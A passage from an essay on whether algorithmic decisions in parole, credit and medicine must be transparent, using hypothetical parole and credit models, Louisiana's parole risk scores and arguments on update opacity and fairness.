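Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that transparency is necessary for trust. On this account, trusting someone with a task requires good reason to believe that they are competent and will act on one's behalf. Suppose a broker earns a client an excellent return by investing in coal, knowing that the client cares deeply about climate change. The client could reasonably feel betrayed, despite the profit. Trusting the broker therefore requires knowing something about how and why the broker makes decisions, and the same applies to an AI system.

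For von Eschenbach, trust requires some understanding but not every detail. A patient can trust a doctor without ten years of medical study, as long as the patient understands enough about why the doctor recommends a treatment. But many opaque systems can't provide even that much explanation, and explanation methods often help only specialists.

Von Eschenbach proposes asking whether the whole arrangement of people and institutions around the system deserves trust. For example, a patient trusts a doctor, who trusts a technician, who understands the tool well enough to judge it. Each of them needs different information. If the arrangement does deserve trust, von Eschenbach accepts that people could be justified in using an opaque system for high-stakes decisions, because the system would not be deciding alone.

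This is realistic, since people already trust aeroplanes and banks this way. It also weakens the claim that the model itself must be transparent, because most people in the chain never see inside it. But the chain can fail without anyone noticing. Ruth might trust Larkfield, which trusts the vendor, which assumes that its customers test the model before they use it. They would all have a reason to feel confident even though nobody had checked the error for self-employed people. On Jacovi and colleagues' definition, Larkfield's trust in the model would be unwarranted, because it would not change if the model got worse.

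### A parole system that gives no reasons

Imagine a state that replaces its parole board with a sealed computer system. The system takes in each prisoner's file and outputs either "release" or "refuse", and no one may ask why. It releases as many people as the old board did, but only 5% of them commit another crime within three years, compared with 15% before.

This record covers only the people the system released. Suppose overcrowding then forces the state to free 1,000 people the system had refused to release, and 700 of them reoffend. The system is clearly good at separating high risks from low ones. But it would also have kept in prison the 300 who did not reoffend, though the old board might have done no better.

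Officials have good reason to believe this system's predictions, and computational reliabilism explains why. The state must still decide how great a risk justifies keeping someone in prison, but it could debate that openly and set a rule. The problem is that a prisoner has no way to contest the decision. Suppose Daniel's file records an assault that another prisoner with the same name committed. He could have quickly pointed this out to a parole board. Instead he stays in prison, so he can never show that he would have kept out of trouble if released. Even if one file in a hundred contains a mistake like this, the system's record could still look excellent.

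To correct this mistake, Daniel needs to see his file, have someone rerun the system on the corrected version, and appeal to a person who can overrule the result, but he does not need to understand the system. He would need more if everything in the file were true but the system counted his father's convictions against him. He could object only if he knew that the system used them, and once he objected, somebody would have to defend the practice.

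A defender of the system could reply that hearings will lead to deaths, because boards will sometimes release dangerous people whom the system would have refused. This is true, but the state could reduce the number of deaths by giving the board the system's prediction as evidence and requiring the board to explain any disagreement.

Louisiana's parole system partly resembles the imaginary system, but it lacks the stipulated record. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk.’* (2025) reports on a law that stops prisoners with moderate or high risk scores from pleading their cases before the parole board. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had such scores, though not all of them were otherwise eligible for parole. Calvin Alexander told ProPublica that he felt "betrayed" when he learned that the state had cancelled his hearing.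 His complaint makes sense if it is about the people who changed the rules, whereas a person can hardly feel betrayed by an object such as a stool.

Louisiana is the only state that uses such scores to exclude people from parole automatically, according to ProPublica. Parole hearings there fell from 1,785 in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office to 714 in the next two, although other changes to the law also contributed. The scoring may not be very complicated, since Louisiana State University, which built the tool, describes using logistic regression, a fairly simple method, for further algorithms of this kind. Even if prisoners could read such a formula, they could not contest the result, because the law gives them nobody to appeal to.

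### Two credit models with the same record

Suppose a lender tests two credit models on 10,000 past borrowers, 2,000 of whom belong to an ethnic minority. Each model would have refused 1,000 people, and in each case 5% of the rest defaulted. But model A relies on missed payments, while model B relies heavily on postcode, which is a good proxy for ethnicity in this city.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
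| Minority borrowers refused | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 500 of 2,000 (25%) |
| Other borrowers refused | 800 of 8,000 (10%) | 500 of 8,000 (6.25%) |
| Default rate among those accepted | 5% | 5% |

An overall accuracy test cannot distinguish these models, but comparing results between ethnic groups does so immediately, as long as the lender knows its borrowers' ethnicity. By testing only overall accuracy, the lender tested one contract, in Jacovi and colleagues' terms, and forgot another.

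The models are harder to tell apart if both refuse exactly the same 1,000 people. This could happen if nearly everyone in the old data who had missed several payments also lived in the same few postcodes. The comparison between groups would then give identical results too. But if a woman who had never missed a payment moved into one of those postcodes, model A would accept her and model B would refuse her. A tester could discover this by changing only the postcode on some applications. If the two models made the same decision on every possible application, it would be hard to say that only one of them relied on postcode.

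So testing can expose model B if somebody thinks to test the postcode. In a model with 300 variables, the stand-in might be a combination of phone model, favourite supermarket and time of application, which few testers would guess. Someone who can see what a model uses has a better chance of finding the right test. This is a strong practical argument for readable models. It is a weaker one for post-hoc explanations, which Adebayo and colleagues found unreliable at revealing cues that nobody suspected.

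Model B is unfair, and making it more accurate would not fix that. Even if using postcodes slightly improved its predictions, no test could determine whether the lender should use them. Von Eschenbach's broker is a close parallel, because it also gets good results in a way that people can reasonably object to. Jacovi and colleagues point out that researchers use several measures of fairness that no model can satisfy all at once, so the lender has to choose one and defend it.

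### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

London's argument applies less well to credit and parole than to diagnosis, and some of the reasons also weaken it within medicine. Véliz and colleagues observe that aspirin works the same way year after year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. If an algorithm has changed since it was tested, the results may be poor evidence of how it works now.

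After an update, a model can give a doctor a different diagnosis than it gave before, even when the doctor enters the same details for a similar patient. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, and the doctor has no way to find out why it changed. Hatherley calls this update opacity. Doctors also learn from experience when to follow a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites research in which people working with a model performed much worse after an update until they had adjusted to the new version. Developers could explain how the new version's answers differ from the old one's, or design updates to keep the old behaviour where possible, but both remedies have significant limitations.

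An algorithm that was once accurate can also become inaccurate when the world changes. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a cancer is and has correctly learned that patients who live near a toxic factory tend to have worse tumours. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps overestimating how serious cancers in that area are, so some patients have surgery they don't need. Doctors would struggle to notice, because once they have removed a tumour, nobody can tell whether it would have remained harmless. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the error. This counts against relying on Durán and Jongsma's indicators, but much less against London, who asks for trials and continued checks.

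The two cases also differ in what people are owed. A patient and a doctor normally want the same thing, and the patient can refuse the aspirin. Larkfield's interests conflict with Ruth's, because it sets its cut-off to protect its profits and refuses some people who would have repaid. If Ruth loses out under a policy that benefits somebody else, Larkfield owes her at least an explanation of the policy and a chance to correct any facts it has wrong about her.

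Patients may be owed reasons too. An algorithm that recommends chemotherapy might implicitly rank a longer life above a less painful one, and Véliz and colleagues worry that neither doctor nor patient could detect this. Durán and Jongsma propose that the system offer several suitable treatments, so that patients can choose according to their own values. That works when the patient has the final say, but not when a hospital refuses someone a scarce transplant. That patient is in much the same position as Ruth.

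### Which decisions suit which position

London's position works best for repeated decisions where everyone wants the same result and errors soon become visible. Reading scans for strokes is a good example, because a hospital can compare the software with specialists, find out within days which was right, and repeat the comparison after every update. A patient gains little from software that is easier to understand but misses more strokes.

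Computational reliabilism is most convincing in scientific research, where a system's output is usually the start of an investigation. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system that helped researchers identify an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. They could assess the suggestion using what they knew about the virus and then test the drug. If the system had been wrong, they would have lost some time and money.

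The demand for transparency is strongest where someone makes a decision about a person against that person's wishes, as in parole, credit, hiring and welfare benefits. Von Eschenbach's wider view, which includes the surrounding institutions, suits large language models better, because nobody can yet interpret one well enough to explain its decisions. This view still requires someone in the chain to have the access and skill to check the model. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel generally favour validation over explanation, but they warn that validation must not become an excuse for opacity and say developers should still invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable.

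A good record can be enough for one use of a model but not for another. If Larkfield used its 800 trees only to forecast next year's total losses, a good record would be enough, because no applicant would lose anything when an individual estimate was wrong. When it uses the same estimates to refuse people, it also needs to be able to answer Ruth's question about the missed payment.
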